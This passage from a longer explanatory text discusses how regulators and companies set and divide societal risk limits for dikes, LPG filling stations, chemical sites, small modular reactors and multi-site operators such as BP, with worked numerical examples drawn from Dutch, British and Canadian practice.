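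The government did some of both when it proposed new flood standards in 2014. *Derivation of new safety standards in the Netherlands*, a set of teaching notes, describes a comparison of the national curve with lines for β between 0.1 and 1. The existing risk was higher than engineers would typically accept, partly because some dikes had a roughly 1 in 100 chance of failing each year, mainly due to weaknesses in the soil. With stricter standards, the curve fell below the line for β = 1. TU Delft uses that value for driving a car, although a family behind a dike has less control over the risk than a driver does.

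The government set a standard for each stretch of dike rather than dividing the national limit by formula. The stretches range from a few kilometres to more than 30 kilometres long, and for each one the government took the strictest of three requirements, based on individual risk, societal risk and economic cost. It also allowed for regional interests such as Schiphol airport. The national comparison led to stricter standards for six areas. The government expects the new standards, in force since 2017, to make floods with more than 100 deaths 15 to 20 times rarer.

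### The case for a national limit

Only a national limit restricts the number of installations as well as the risk at each one. Under a fixed national limit, a government that wants more plants has to make the existing ones safer or openly accept more disasters.

A national total also lets a government compare hazards. Jonkman finds that for events with more than 100 deaths, the flood risk in South Holland alone exceeds the combined national risk from airports and from storing and transporting dangerous goods. Dutch road traffic killed 940 people in 2003, but no single accident killed more than a few people. A government that looked at one dike or one chemical plant at a time could easily miss these differences and spend its safety budget on the wrong hazard.

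Flooding probably suits a national limit better than any other hazard discussed so far. The state is responsible for the main defences, it can strengthen the dikes where that saves the most lives, and no company can claim an unfair share. Even so, *The use of individual and societal risk criteria* notes proposals to judge societal risk separately for each dike ring, because existing standards already apply to rings and work on a ring mostly affects the people inside it. The paper suggests the water system as an alternative, because it covers the rings that one storm or river flood is likely to hit. A water system makes more sense than a country as the unit when events rarely spread from one system to another.

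### Small countries, new plants and responsibility for the total

A national limit has to change with the size of the country, but it is not obvious how. Suppose a country has a tenth of the Dutch population and 100 plants instead of 1,000. The table shows the resulting limit for each plant.

| National limit on E + 3σ | C for each plant | Compared with the Dutch line |
|---|---|---|
| 3, as for the Netherlands | 0.01 | ten times laxer |
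| 0.3, in proportion to population | 0.0001 | ten times stricter |
| 0.95, in proportion to the square root of population | 0.001 | the same |

Keeping the same number of deaths allows the small country as many large accidents as one with ten times its population. Scaling the number down in proportion puts identical plants under very different rules on the two sides of a border, which would give companies a reason to build on the laxer side. Scaling by the square root gives both countries the same line for one plant, but then the national limit is unnecessary because the regulator could have started with that line. In a small country with one very large plant, that plant could also use up the entire national limit even if it were safer than any similar plant abroad.

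New companies also make a national limit difficult to divide. If the number of plants rises from 1,000 to 1,100 and all have equal shares, C falls from 0.001 to 0.00091, and every plant already at its limit must cut its accident frequency by 9%. Existing companies would therefore have good reason to oppose any newcomer, however safe. Giving existing plants permanent shares would protect them from these cuts, but it would also keep out a new plant that could replace an older and more dangerous one. Stallen, Geerts and Vrijling (1996), in *Three Conceptions of Quantified Societal Risk*, describe models of societal risk as ways to distribute social costs, including the cost of safety measures and of land that nobody may use. A share of a national limit is worth money because it affects who bears these costs, so a regulator should expect companies to fight over it.

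Finally, someone has to be responsible for the total. A local authority that approves houses behind a dike gains residents and tax revenue, while the extra deaths a flood could cause barely change the national figure. If many authorities do the same, the total rises and the central government has to pay for higher dikes. For chemical plants, residents can challenge a local authority in court if it ignores the rules on risk. But if the Dutch government fails to meet its own flood standards because it has not set aside the money, a legal challenge won't succeed. Legal standards still make such a failure hard to hide, and the analysts say the standards have worked well in setting the government's priorities.

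Before adopting a national limit, a government should decide which body will keep the total up to date and what that body must do when the total reaches the limit. Without a required response, the limit has no effect. For dikes, the obvious response is to strengthen the worst ones. For chemical plants, the body would need the power to refuse new permits, and probably also to make existing companies reduce their risks.

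## How regulators dealt with many small installations

To keep a national total of societal risk up to date, a regulator has to decide how to treat filling stations, cold stores and chemical warehouses. A country may have thousands of them, and each can easily meet a limit written for a refinery.

Suppose a regulator allows each installation 10 accidents per million years that kill ten or more people. The country has 10 large chemical plants and 2,000 filling stations.

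| | Large plants | Filling stations |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 10 | 2,000 |
| Accidents at each, per million years | 50 | 2 |
| Compared with the limit | Five times over | One fifth of it |
| Total for the group, per million years | 500 | 4,000 |

The regulator would concentrate on the ten plants that fail, although the stations together have eight times as many accidents. Studying every station in full would also be slow and expensive. The Netherlands carries out about 250 full risk studies a year, according to *Evaluation of the Use of the Prescribed Quantitative Risk Assessment Method* (Uijt de Haag, Gooijer and colleagues, 2013). At that rate, studying 2,000 stations would take eight years.

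Small sources can also make up most of a local authority's work. In 2012 a Dutch safety region hired the consultancy Prevent Adviesgroep to write risk reports on 24 installations in eight municipalities. Nineteen were LPG filling stations, three were ammonia cooling plants and two were chemical stores.

### Leaving small sites out

The simplest way to deal with many small installations is a quantity threshold, which applies a rule only to sites that hold more than a set amount of a dangerous substance. European law on major hazards uses such thresholds to divide sites into an upper and a lower tier. According to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency, Flanders does not require a quantitative risk study from lower-tier sites, although a local authority may ask for one before it approves a site.

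Flanders also applies its societal limit only to accidents with at least ten deaths, but companies must still show that they have taken all necessary precautions against smaller ones. Suppose 1,000 small sites each have one possible accident, which would kill nine people and is expected once in 10,000 years. On average, one of these sites will have its accident every ten years, and none of these accidents will count towards the limit.

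A threshold on stored quantity saves a lot of work when a few sites account for most of the risk. It works badly when the quantity stored is a poor guide to the risk, as at LPG stations. RIVM's step-by-step guide, *Stappenplan GR berekening LPG tankstations* (2008), attributes the whole societal risk at a station to an explosion of the delivery tanker when the tanker has no heat-resistant coating. A station that sells more fuel generally needs more deliveries, which makes an explosion more likely.

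If a threshold is based on tank size, a station owner could install a smaller tank to get below it, then need more deliveries to sell the same amount of fuel. The station would leave the regulator's list even though its risk had increased. A threshold based on yearly sales avoids this. A Dutch decree on tanker linings, published in the government's Officiële bekendmakingen, covers only stations that sell more than 50 cubic metres of LPG a year.

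### Fixed distances in place of a study

Dutch authorities use a table of fixed safety distances for many small installations and keep full studies for complex ones. Uijt de Haag and colleagues give the division:

| Type of installation | Method |
|---|---|
| LPG filling stations | Fixed distances |
| Cooling plants with less than 10 tonnes of ammonia | Fixed distances |
| Cooling plants with more than 10 tonnes of ammonia | Full study |
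| Warehouses with storage areas below 2,500 m² | Fixed distances |
| Warehouses with storage areas above 2,500 m² | Full study |
| Stores of ammonium nitrate fertiliser | Fixed distances |
| Sites under the European major-hazard directive | Full study |
| Railway shunting yards | Full study |

They justify this by proportionality, the principle that the effort put into an assessment should match the risk. Here a small quantity changes the method of assessment but doesn't exempt the site from control.

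RIVM calculates the safety distances once, for a standard station. It finds the distance at which an unprotected person's risk of death falls to one in a million a year, and local authorities keep homes outside that distance. For two stations in a local plan on Ruimtelijkeplannen.nl, a Dutch website for planning documents, the distances are 45 metres from the tanker's unloading point, 25 metres from the storage tank and 15 metres from the pump.

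These distances protect individuals, but they don't limit how many people live just beyond them. RIVM's *GR tabel voor LPG tankstations die voldoen aan het LPG convenant* (2009) adds a second table that gives the largest number of people who may be present between the safety distance and 150 metres. For a station that sells 500 cubic metres a year, the maximum is between 330 and 450 people, depending on the safety situation. The lower figure is equivalent to about 48 people per hectare. For 1,000 cubic metres a year, it falls to 300. A planning official can therefore check a standard station against the societal limit by counting people, without risk software.

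This works only if the stations are alike. The Publicatiereeks Gevaarlijke Stoffen's *LPG*, part of a Dutch series of safety guidelines, sets standard requirements that authorities use when issuing permits and inspecting stations. A company may choose a different measure if it is equally safe.

The Danish agency notes that the fixed distances in tables are often larger than a full study would give. That wastes some land, but it is reasonable because it avoids hundreds of studies. A more serious weakness is that each station gets its own allowance, so the table doesn't limit the number of stations in a town.

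A fixed distance also gives an owner little reason to improve a station beyond the standard, because improvements don't shorten the distance. Uijt de Haag and colleagues report a similar complaint about full studies in the Netherlands, where analysts must use prescribed failure frequencies and find it hard to get credit for preventive measures.

### Cheaper studies and risk scores

Around 1980, the Rijnmond authority, which governed the port area of Rotterdam, wanted to know the risk from the area's whole industrial complex. It had already commissioned a detailed study of six installations, in which analysts tried to identify every way each one could fail. That method was much too laborious to apply to every installation in the area that could cause a major accident.

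Cox and Comer, in *Development of Low-Cost Risk Analysis Methods for Process Plant*, describe two cheaper methods, both of which had to produce F-N curves. The first is a simplified version of the original study:

1. List the ways in which dangerous material could escape, and let a computer generate the pipe breaks, which are the largest group.
2. Do one short calculation for each escape, such as how far the vapour would travel in standard weather.
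3. Match the result to the closest of a set of standard accidents, whose effects the analysts have worked out in advance.
4. Add up the frequencies for each standard accident, then include the local weather, population and sources of ignition.

The second method estimates the risk from a few features of the plant rather than from individual accidents. Cox and Comer studied a version that uses two features, how unreliable the plant is and how much harm it could do. They considered the first method best for a particular plant or complex, and the second for ranking or surveying a very large number of plants.

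Unlike a threshold, both methods give every installation an F-N curve, however rough, so the authority can add up the curves. Random errors at different plants will partly cancel out in the total, but shared errors will not, so if the standard failure frequencies are three times too high, the total will be too. Cox and Comer put getting the frequencies right relative to each other ahead of getting their absolute level right. This suits ranking plants but not comparing their total with a national limit.

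In Britain, HSE used scores instead of F-N curves for many decisions. Carter, Hirst and colleagues (2001), in *Numerical Risk Assessment and Land Use Planning*, define a risk integral, which multiplies each death toll N by the frequency F of accidents with that toll or more and adds up the results. For one accident that kills n people and happens f times per million years, the score is

f × n(n + 1)/2

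Doubling the death toll therefore roughly quadruples the score.

To screen a proposed installation, HSE estimated its score from the worst accident alone, as about f × n², where f is the accident's frequency per million years and n is the number of deaths. This assumes that the F-N curve has a slope of −1. HSE looked no further if the score was 10,000 or less and no existing buildings nearby were clearly unsuitable. An accident that kills 100 people once in a million years scores 10,000. That frequency is also on HSE's lower line for 100 deaths, so the screening level seems reasonable for one site. But HSE could approve 100 such sites in succession without the score for any of them rising.

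For new housing near an existing site, HSE divided the risk integral by the area of the development and treated about 2,500 as the boundary of significant risk. In Carter and colleagues' example of 30 houses on 1.2 hectares, where the risk is one in a million a year, the formula gives about 2,400 if each house has 2.5 residents. An application for 60 houses on 2.4 hectares at the same risk would score about 4,700 and exceed the boundary. Two separate applications for 30 houses would each score about 2,400 and pass.

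O'Donnell (2009), in *Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment*, calls this tactic "salami slicing". He warns that it can produce inconsistent decisions when a score gives extra weight to large accidents. Expected deaths don't have this problem because they add up. A review for HSE found that most opinion favoured leaving the extra weight out of the calculation and considering it when making the decision.

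HSE later commissioned a study of an intermediate tool. HSE's *Development of an intermediate societal risk methodology* describes it as intended to be more precise than the approximate score but to need less work than a full F-N curve.

For some small LPG sites, HSE could set planning zones without using accident frequencies. Flames from a leak could make a storage tank fail within about 15 minutes and produce a fireball, so HSE could base the zones on how far the fireball would reach. This method is simple and cautious, but it doesn't show how often such a fireball would happen across the country.

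Carter and colleagues also prefer professional judgement, backed by suitable information, to a study when an improvement costs about as much as the analysis. Suppose a valve costs £10,000 and a study of whether the site needs it also costs £10,000. Fitting the valve without a study costs £10,000, while doing the study first costs £10,000 if the valve is unnecessary and £20,000 if it is needed. A study could be worthwhile for 500 identical sites, because a single £10,000 study could show whether to spend £5 million on valves.

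### One programme for all Dutch LPG stations

LPG stations were similar enough for a shared solution. In 2004, Dutch studies of the whole LPG supply chain found that 400 stations had a problem with individual risk and 548 exceeded the societal limit. About 200 were urgent cases, with homes or other vulnerable buildings where the individual risk was above one in 100,000 a year. The figures come from an agreement between the government and the LPG industry, published in the Staatscourant, the government gazette (2005).

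The main danger to groups of people was again the delivery tanker. If a fire heats the tanker for long enough, its steel wall fails and the liquid inside escapes almost at once. The gas then expands, ignites and becomes a fireball that can cause many casualties (Staatscourant, 2016). Dutch guidelines had already included measures to improve the tankers. The foreword to *LPG-tankwagens* (Publicatiereeks Gevaarlijke Stoffen, 2005), which reissues guidance from 1984, links some of the required equipment to safety problems at existing stations.

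The government considered replacing LPG with other fuels, and a cost-benefit analysis favoured this on economic grounds. But it wanted a solution with the widest possible support, and LPG was a relatively clean fuel at the time. It therefore agreed on a programme with the industry, with a deadline of 1 January 2010:

1. The industry would fit every delivery tanker with a better hose, which is less likely to leak or break.
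2. It would also give every tanker a heat-resistant coating that protects it from fire for at least one hour and preferably two.
3. The government, in consultation with the industry, would then work out which stations still had a problem.
4. Those stations would stop selling LPG, move the point where tankers unload, or move altogether.

The industry had to pay for the equipment and for dealing with the remaining stations, although it could use existing tax relief for environmental investments.

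Starting with the tankers was sensible because each one supplies many stations. If 100 tankers supply 2,000 stations, for example, coating them reduces the risk at all 2,000 sites and along the roads between them, and is probably much cheaper than rebuilding even a few hundred stations. But the coating only delays the explosion, so the benefit also depends on the fire brigade. The environment ministry therefore promised to do what it could to get the coating included in emergency plans.

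Under the agreement, the fuel industry was also not responsible if a station exceeded the societal limit because of a building permit or local plan approved after 27 October 2004. Without this clause, a municipality could have approved flats beside a station and left the industry responsible for the extra risk.

Until 2010, regulators allowed existing LPG stations smaller safety distances than new ones because they expected improvements that the industry had not yet finished, according to *Risicoanalyse tankstation LPG* (Ruimtelijkeplannen.nl). The industry then invested in coating its tankers, according to a further agreement in the Staatscourant (2016).

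RIVM's *Effect of risk reducing measures on safety distance of LPG filling stations* (2022) found that without the coating and the better hose, safety distances could be more than twice as large. Doubling a distance of 45 metres would increase the area without homes from about 0.6 to 2.5 hectares. RIVM expected most Dutch tankers to have both, but the measures were not mandatory.

The legal basis for the coating was the weak point. Under European law, a country cannot set stricter construction requirements for such tankers than an international agreement does. In *X v College van burgemeester en wethouders van de gemeente Purmerend* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether that rule prevents a Dutch authority from requiring a station to use only coated tankers. In January 2022 the Dutch Council of State ruled that analysts must assume tankers without the coating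 when assessing both individual and societal risk. According to a planning document on Ruimtelijkeplannen.nl (2023), the ministry then said that the fixed distances for individual risk no longer applied, although analysts could still assume the better hose.

Residents were in no more danger the day after the ruling, because the same tankers were making the same deliveries. But the ruling had undermined the distances for every station at once. If each station had relied on its own precautions, a ruling about tankers would probably have affected fewer of them. A regulator that adopts a single measure for a whole class should therefore first make sure it has the power to require that measure.

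A later study, RIVM's *The likelihood of transfer incidents when supplying LPG filling stations*, suggests a partial solution. RIVM considers the current distances still suitable at stations that protect the tanker well enough from collisions and nearby fires. This makes each station partly responsible for safety again, so someone has to check the stations individually.

The programme had no limit on the combined risk of all stations. If each of the 548 stations over the societal limit had ended up exactly on the Dutch line for ten deaths, those stations alone would have an accident with ten or more deaths every 180 years on average. That may be tolerable for a whole country, but the agreement includes no judgement on this.

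### Britain's 50 highest-risk sites

HSE came closer to a national total for chemical sites. From 1999, new regulations required operators of the largest sites to report what major accidents could happen, how likely they were and how many people they could affect. HSE used this information to estimate the societal risk around all of Britain's major-hazard sites. O'Donnell reports that about 50 of roughly 1,400 sites exceeded HSE's limit of one accident killing 50 or more people every 5,000 years.

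If these estimates are right and the accidents are independent, the 50 sites together would average more than 50 such accidents in 5,000 years, or more than one a century. The chance of at least one in any given century is more than 63%.

The other 1,350 sites all met the limit, but they could still account for most of the risk:

| Average risk at the other 1,350 sites | Expected accidents per century |
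|---|---|
| Exactly at the limit | 27 |
| One tenth of the limit | 2.7 |
| One 27th of the limit | 1 |
| One hundredth of the limit | 0.27 |

If the complying sites averaged only one 27th of the limit, their combined risk would equal the minimum combined risk of the 50 sites that exceeded it. A ranking is a good way to find the worst sites, but a regulator also needs risk estimates for the rest to know how much of the national risk it has dealt with.

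There are good reasons to think the estimates were too high. O'Donnell writes that for planning purposes HSE generally uses typical industry data and cautious assumptions. It also has to assume that a site holds the full quantity allowed by its legal consent, even if the company normally keeps much less. He also describes the limit as covering accidents that "could harm" 50 people, but the limit is about deaths. If the frequencies were ten times too high, the minimum for the 50 sites would fall to one accident in 1,000 years. Even so, HSE had enough reason to examine these sites more closely.

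HSE's planning advice on proposed new developments had not taken account of people already living nearby, so HSE concentrated on the population around the sites instead of setting a national limit. A public consultation in 2007 and the board that investigated the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot both supported looking at the total population at risk. HSE then set up an advisory group of specialists and another of local planning authorities, and tested its methods around seven major-hazard sites in three volunteer areas.

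The trials compared the risk for the present population with the risk after each area had carried out its development plans. HSE also tried a map divided into one-hectare squares, which marked a square as unsuitable for further development if it had more than 0.01 expected deaths a year. For most developments, HSE expected to look up to twice as far from the site as under its existing system.

In 2009 HSE planned to introduce the new approach in 2010 or 2011 if other government departments agreed. Their agreement mattered because stricter advice could prevent new housing. Planning advice can only stop the risk from growing. To reduce it, companies would have to make their sites safer or accept consents for smaller quantities of hazardous substances, and O'Donnell notes that they may be reluctant to lose the flexibility their current consents give them.

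### A large reactor and a dozen small ones

Nuclear regulators may soon have to deal with many small sources as well. A small modular reactor produces much less power than a conventional reactor, and a company can put several at one plant. In *Basis for Regulatory Requirements for Design and Safety Analysis*, Harwood and Khouaja argue that current safety criteria are "blind to size and number of reactors" because regulators set them per reactor-year. Harwood has retired from Canada's nuclear regulator and Khouaja is a consultant, so this is not the regulator's official position.

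Suppose a regulator allows each reactor one large release of radioactive material per million years. A company can build one 1,200-megawatt reactor or twelve 100-megawatt reactors. A release from the large reactor would eventually kill 1,200 people. The table assumes every reactor is exactly at the limit.

| Plant | Releases per million years | Deaths in each | Expected deaths per million years |
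|---|---|---|---|
| One large reactor | 1 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Twelve small ones, harm in proportion to size | 12 | 100 | 1,200 |
| Twelve small ones, each as harmful as the large one | 12 | 1,200 | 14,400 |
| Twelve small ones that always fail together | 1 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

If harm is proportional to size, the small reactors have twelve times as many accidents but the same expected deaths. On a criterion line with a = 2, they would use a twelfth as much of the limit as the large reactor. The third case is possible because existing criteria often limit the amount released, not the fraction. Harwood and Khouaja point out that a small reactor could therefore release a larger fraction of its contents and still comply. In the last case, a shared failure removes the advantage of smaller accidents. The 2026 American study of a two-reactor site gives some reassurance about joint accidents, but it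 doesn't show what would happen with twelve reactors sharing a building or a control room.

More frequent accidents raise the same question. Harwood and Khouaja consider an accident that happens once in 100 years and gives the most exposed person a radiation dose of 20 millisieverts, a typical regulatory limit. Using the standard estimate of a 5.5% cancer risk per sievert, they calculate

0.055 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.000011

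or a risk of 1.1 in 100,000 a year. If the same person lives beside ten reactors that each have such an accident once in 100 years, the risk becomes 1.1 in 10,000. This is slightly above the highest risk that HSE thinks any member of the public should bear from a single large plant, although each reactor meets its own dose limit. (The estimate assumes that even small doses cause cancer in proportion to their size, which Harwood and Khouaja consider overly cautious.)

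They think the same dose limit is too strict for very rare accidents, because an accident that happens once in 100,000 years adds a risk of only about one in 90 million a year. They also object that a single small reactor gets the same release limit as a large one, although it brings less benefit. They want the criteria to reflect benefit as well as risk, rather than simply being stricter for small reactors.

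The main proposal is to set criteria per unit of energy. Suppose a country needs 12,000 megawatts, which it can get from 10 large reactors or 120 small ones. A limit of one release per million years for each reactor would allow 10 releases per million years from the large reactors and 120 from the small ones. A limit per unit of energy would allow the same total however many reactors supply the power.

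However, a limit on releases per unit of energy would be too strict for small reactors if their accidents kill fewer people. In the example, each small reactor would have to be twelve times less likely to have a release, and total expected deaths would be a twelfth of those from large reactors. A limit on expected deaths per unit of energy would avoid this and make nuclear power easier to compare with the alternatives. Harwood and Khouaja cite estimates of 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour for nuclear power, 2.82 for natural gas and 24.62 for coal, which include deaths from accidents and air pollution.

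They also recommend a target for cumulative risk, which adds up the frequencies of all accidents above a given level of harm. Current dose limits apply to one accident at a time, so a complicated reactor with 50 possible accidents can pass as easily as a simple one with five. American industry guidance for reactors not cooled by ordinary water already includes a cumulative measure.

A limit per plant would partly solve the problem of several reactors in one place, but the regulator would have to define "plant" so that a company couldn't split one to get a second allowance. Under a limit per site, an old reactor may already use up most of the allowance and keep out a much safer new one. A chemical works next door doesn't count towards the limit, even if it is more dangerous to the same neighbours.

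Of these proposals, setting the limit by energy output is the best for comparing whole nuclear programmes, because dividing the same output among more reactors brings no advantage. It does little to protect people who live beside a plant, since a plant with a larger output would be allowed to impose more risk on them. A regulator that adopts it should therefore separately limit the total risk to neighbours from all the reactors at a site. If an old reactor already uses most of that limit, the regulator could require the company to improve or close it before adding new ones.

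## Limits for a company with many sites

A company that runs an old reactor beside several new ones can decide which to improve and which to close. Companies with dozens of sites routinely make such choices. In Britain's offshore oil industry, it is not uncommon for companies to set their own risk limits, according to Oil & Gas UK's *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014). A company can apply such a limit to the operator as a whole by adding together the accidents at every site it controls.

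### What one company's sites share

Accidents at sites hundreds of kilometres apart can have the same causes if one company runs the sites. Head office may set maintenance budgets, choose valve designs and decide how quickly to replace old equipment. According to guidance from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the safety management of one site may depend on a system developed for a whole company or group. If that system is poor, the risk rises at every site, although any accidents needn't happen at the same time.

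In March 2005 an accident at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board blamed organisational and safety deficiencies at all levels of the corporation, and an independent panel found "material deficiencies" in safety at BP's five American refineries. A regulator that looked at one refinery at a time could have mistaken these deficiencies for five separate problems. But sites with the same owner may still be managed differently. BP had acquired several of these refineries by merging with Amoco and buying Arco, and years later their safety cultures still differed widely.

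The sites also all depend on the company's survival. TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria* warns that one accident with many deaths can seriously threaten the operating company's future. It suggests that a company without a regulatory limit should ask how often such accidents could happen before the reaction of shareholders, regulators, the media and the public put its survival at risk.

Suppose a company with 40 sites will accept a 1% chance of such an accident in 20 years. That is about one accident per 2,000 years for the company, or one per 80,000 years for each site. If it sold 39 of the sites, the company's risk would fall sharply, but a family living beside the remaining site would be no safer.

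### BP's reporting line

BP built a company-wide system around F-N curves, which it called the Major Accident Risk process. Considine and Hall (2009), in *The major accident risk (MAR) process*, present it as a way to develop a risk profile for a large multinational oil company. Ditchburn and David (2006), in *Understanding Major Accident Hazard Management*, describe how it worked at BP's business in Trinidad and Tobago:

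1. The head of each business unit establishes the unit's F-N curve.
2. The unit compares the curve with a reporting line, which is higher for units with a larger throughput of oil and gas.
3. If the curve is above the line, the head of the unit reports it to BP's group management, with a plan to get below the line by an agreed date.
4. If the curve is below the line, the report goes only to the managers of that branch of the business.
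5. In both cases the unit must keep reducing its risk.

Crossing the line brought the risk to the attention of managers responsible for the whole group, but did not automatically stop production. The line applied to one business unit, which can contain several facilities, so it did not limit BP's total risk.

Because the line is proportional to throughput, it falls as an oil field runs down. If production halves, the permitted accident frequency halves too, even if the plant and the number of workers stay the same. This makes sense if output is what justifies the risk, and it puts pressure on managers to keep improving old plant. But when a plant's production grows, the limit also allows its neighbours to be exposed to more frequent accidents.

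BP also spent more to prevent large accidents. Ditchburn and David give the maximum expenditure to avert an accident with N deaths as

X = y × N^1.5

where y is the expenditure to avert a single death. If y is £2 million, the maximum for an accident with 100 deaths is £2 billion, or £20 million per death. Suppose a measure would prevent one such accident per 10,000 years and would last for 20 years. The company could justify spending £4 million on it, compared with £400,000 if it valued every death equally.

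Ditchburn and David list two remaining options when further risk reductions cost too much for the benefit. The company can decommission the facility or sell it. Decommissioning removes the hazard. A sale takes the facility out of BP's figures but leaves the neighbours with the same plant, perhaps under an owner with less money to spend on it.

A company's total risk can obscure the risk at its worst site. According to the US Department of Energy's *Safety Advisory 2007-02* (2007), information about individual BP refineries got lost as staff combined it on the way up the reporting chain. A company that adds up its risks should therefore keep each site's figure next to the total.

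### Ranking dams and refineries

BC Hydro, the public electricity company in British Columbia, scores each known defect at its dams from 0 to 10 on a Vulnerability Index. A higher score means the defect is more likely to make the dam perform poorly. BC Hydro's *Dam Safety Report F26Q4* shows each dam as a bar made up of its defects' scores, and orders the bars by the harm that a failure could cause downstream. The dams to look at first are those with tall bars at the high-consequence end.

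The index is not a limit, either for one dam or for all of them. In a presentation on its dam safety programme, BC Hydro concluded that the index was the wrong tool for justifying work on a dam, and that its corporate risk matrix was "not granular enough". It therefore asked how much risk is tolerable, using an example F-N graph from the Canadian Dam Association with three bands like the British ones. The graph's vertical axis shows the "probability of more than N fatalities", without specifying whether that covers one dam or all of an owner's dams. For an owner with 40 dams, the first reading allows 40 times as much total risk as the second.

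The presentation also includes a history of such limits, according to which the US Bureau of Reclamation's 1986 guidelines on decision analysis had no criteria. An owner can use a ranking alone to decide which dam to repair first, but needs a limit to decide when to stop.

Dams on the same river are better assessed together, because water from a failed dam can destroy the next one downstream. An owner that assesses each dam separately could miss this accident, much as two neighbouring chemical companies can each leave out part of an explosion that crosses the fence between them.

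*Preventing Major Accident Events at OMV*, a case study from the software supplier Wolters Kluwer, describes how the Austrian oil company OMV chose which of its more than 50 sites to study in detail. The company ranked them by their potential for accidents that could threaten its survival. It included its Vienna refinery, which is close to the city and supplies the airport, but did not class its refinery in the German countryside as high-risk. This is a sensible way to start, but it gives little weight to how often accidents happen. A remote refinery may also have hundreds of workers, whose deaths would count towards any total that includes employees.

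### Dividing a site's limit among scenarios

Oil & Gas UK notes that most decisions have relatively little effect on a facility's total risk, so a limit on the total rarely influences them. If a site has 80 accidents per million years and is allowed 100, it passes with or without a valve that would prevent two of them. Engineers therefore set a target for each accident scenario.

The usual method is layer-of-protection analysis. The engineer estimates how often an event that could start the accident happens, then multiplies this by the chance that each independent safeguard fails and the chance that people are in harm's way. If the result is above the target, the engineer uses the gap to work out how reliable a new safeguard must be.

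Suppose a site's limit is 100 accidents per million years that kill ten or more people, and its engineers have identified 20 scenarios that would each kill ten. If the company keeps 20% of the limit in reserve and divides the rest equally, the limit for each scenario is four accidents per million years.

One of the scenarios is a tank that overflows. Its level gauge fails once in ten years, or 100,000 times per million years. The operator misses the alarm one time in ten, and one overflow in 50 catches fire with ten people nearby. The frequency is

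100,000 × 1/10 × 1/50 = 200 per million years

To reach the target of four, the company needs an automatic shut-off that fails at most once in 50 times. The table shows the results for other targets.

| Target for each scenario | Accidents per million years | Total for 20 scenarios | Shut-off may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole site limit | 100 | 2,000 | once in 2 times |
| One tenth of it | 10 | 200 | once in 20 times |
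| One twentieth of it | 5 | 100 | once in 40 times |
| One twentieth, after the reserve | 4 | 80 | once in 50 times |

The first row shows the effect of mistakenly applying the whole-site limit to each scenario, which lets the site have 20 times as many accidents as the limit allows. A shut-off that works only half the time would then be good enough.

The second row is the rule of thumb that Stanley and colleagues recommend. For an existing site, they take the middle of the British band, which is 100 accidents per million years for ten deaths, and divide it by ten to get a target for each scenario. For a new site they start from the lower line, which makes the target ten times stricter. If an existing site has 20 scenarios of this size instead of ten, the rule allows twice the site's limit. Stanley and colleagues also advise against using layer-of-protection analysis for accidents that would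 kill more than ten people, which they say need a more sophisticated study.

The reserve is mainly for scenarios that the engineers missed or counted wrongly. In *Joining up the dots*, Woodford-Phillips and Beedle (2019) use both the frequency of each scenario and the number of equivalent scenarios on a site as inputs to the societal risk calculation. If the overflow scenario in the example stands for six identical tanks, it accounts for 24 accidents per million years instead of four. The site's total then rises from 80 to 100, which uses up the reserve.

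A company can also use the reserve for a scenario that would be very expensive to bring down to its target. But Baybutt points out that a site can meet its overall limit while one process area or one group of people bears most of the risk, so he recommends dividing the limit across the site as well as checking the total.

### The operator as a regulatory unit

A regulator could set a limit for each company, but the result would depend heavily on who owns which site. The table compares a limit of 100 accidents per million years for each company with a limit of 10 for each site. It assumes that all the sites are alike and that a company with several sites divides its allowance equally among them.

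| Ownership | Allowed at each site, company limit | Allowed at each site, site limit |
|---|---|---|
| One company with one site | 100 | 10 |
| One company with ten sites | 10 | 10 |
| The same ten sites, split among ten companies | 100 | 10 |

Under the company limit, people who live beside a small firm's only site may face ten times the risk of those beside one of a large firm's ten sites. Baybutt makes the same point about limits that companies set for themselves, noting that a firm with ten facilities would have to run each at a tenth of the risk allowed at a firm with only one. A large firm would also have a reason not to buy a badly run plant, even if it could make the plant safer.

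A large firm can afford better engineers, so a regulator may fairly ask somewhat more of it, but hardly more with every site it buys. It is better to scale the limit to the number of sites or their output, as BP did for its business units. With an allowance of 10 for each site, a company with ten sites gets 100 and a company with one gets 10.

Scaling also removes most of the benefit of splitting a company into subsidiaries. Under a fixed limit, the regulator has to add up the risk from all the sites under the same parent company, whatever name is on the permit. This is easy when the parent owns everything, but many oil and chemical plants are joint ventures. If two companies each own half of a plant, the regulator could count its full risk towards both companies' limits but only once in the national total, as with an accident that involves two sites.

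Two companies that each meet a fixed limit can exceed it when they merge, even though nothing has changed at any plant. The regulator can let each site's allowance transfer to the new owner, or give the merged company a few years to comply. A delay is reasonable because merged companies don't immediately share management, as BP's refineries showed. Transferable allowances are fairer, but they make the company limit little more than the sum of its site limits.

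Even a scaled limit lets a company decide where the risk will be. A company with ten sites and an allowance of 100 accidents per million years could have 91 at one site and one at each of the others. This might save money if the first site is expensive to improve, but it would leave that site's neighbours with nearly all the risk. The regulator can prevent this by also keeping a limit for each site.

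A national regulator can't inspect a multinational's foreign sites or order them to close, and a risk total that leaves them out may miss the first signs of bad management. The regulator could at least require the company to report serious accidents at those sites.

### A fault repeated at every site

The best argument for a company-wide total is that a limit for each site can miss a shared fault. Suppose a company has 20 sites, each with 30 accidents per million years and a limit of 100. The company fits a new type of relief valve at every site, and a flaw in the valve raises each site's figure to 90. Every site still passes, but the company's total has risen from 600 to 1,800. The company could remove two thirds of its risk by replacing that one type of valve.

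Neither limit would reveal a flaw that nobody had noticed, because the estimates would still assume that the valve works. But a company that compares its sites can notice the flaw sooner. If each site tests ten valves a year and one test in 100 fails, a single site has a failure about once in ten years, and an engineer there could easily dismiss it as bad luck. A company with 20 such sites has about two failures a year.

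BP's later systems are meant to find such patterns. Bulgachev, Cromarty and colleagues (2021) describe how its wells organisation identified nine major accident risks, such as losing control of a well, and gave staff on every rig the same checklists for the safeguards against them. Each rig and region deals with its own gaps, and a central team collects the findings every month to look for common problems.

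In September 2010, five months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, BP announced a company-wide safety function with experts in its operating units. According to PropertyCasualty360's *BP Starts New RM Program* (2010), the safety function could intervene in all of BP's technical activities and would audit whether operations followed common standards. Common standards make sites easier to compare, but a mistake in a standard affects every site that follows it.

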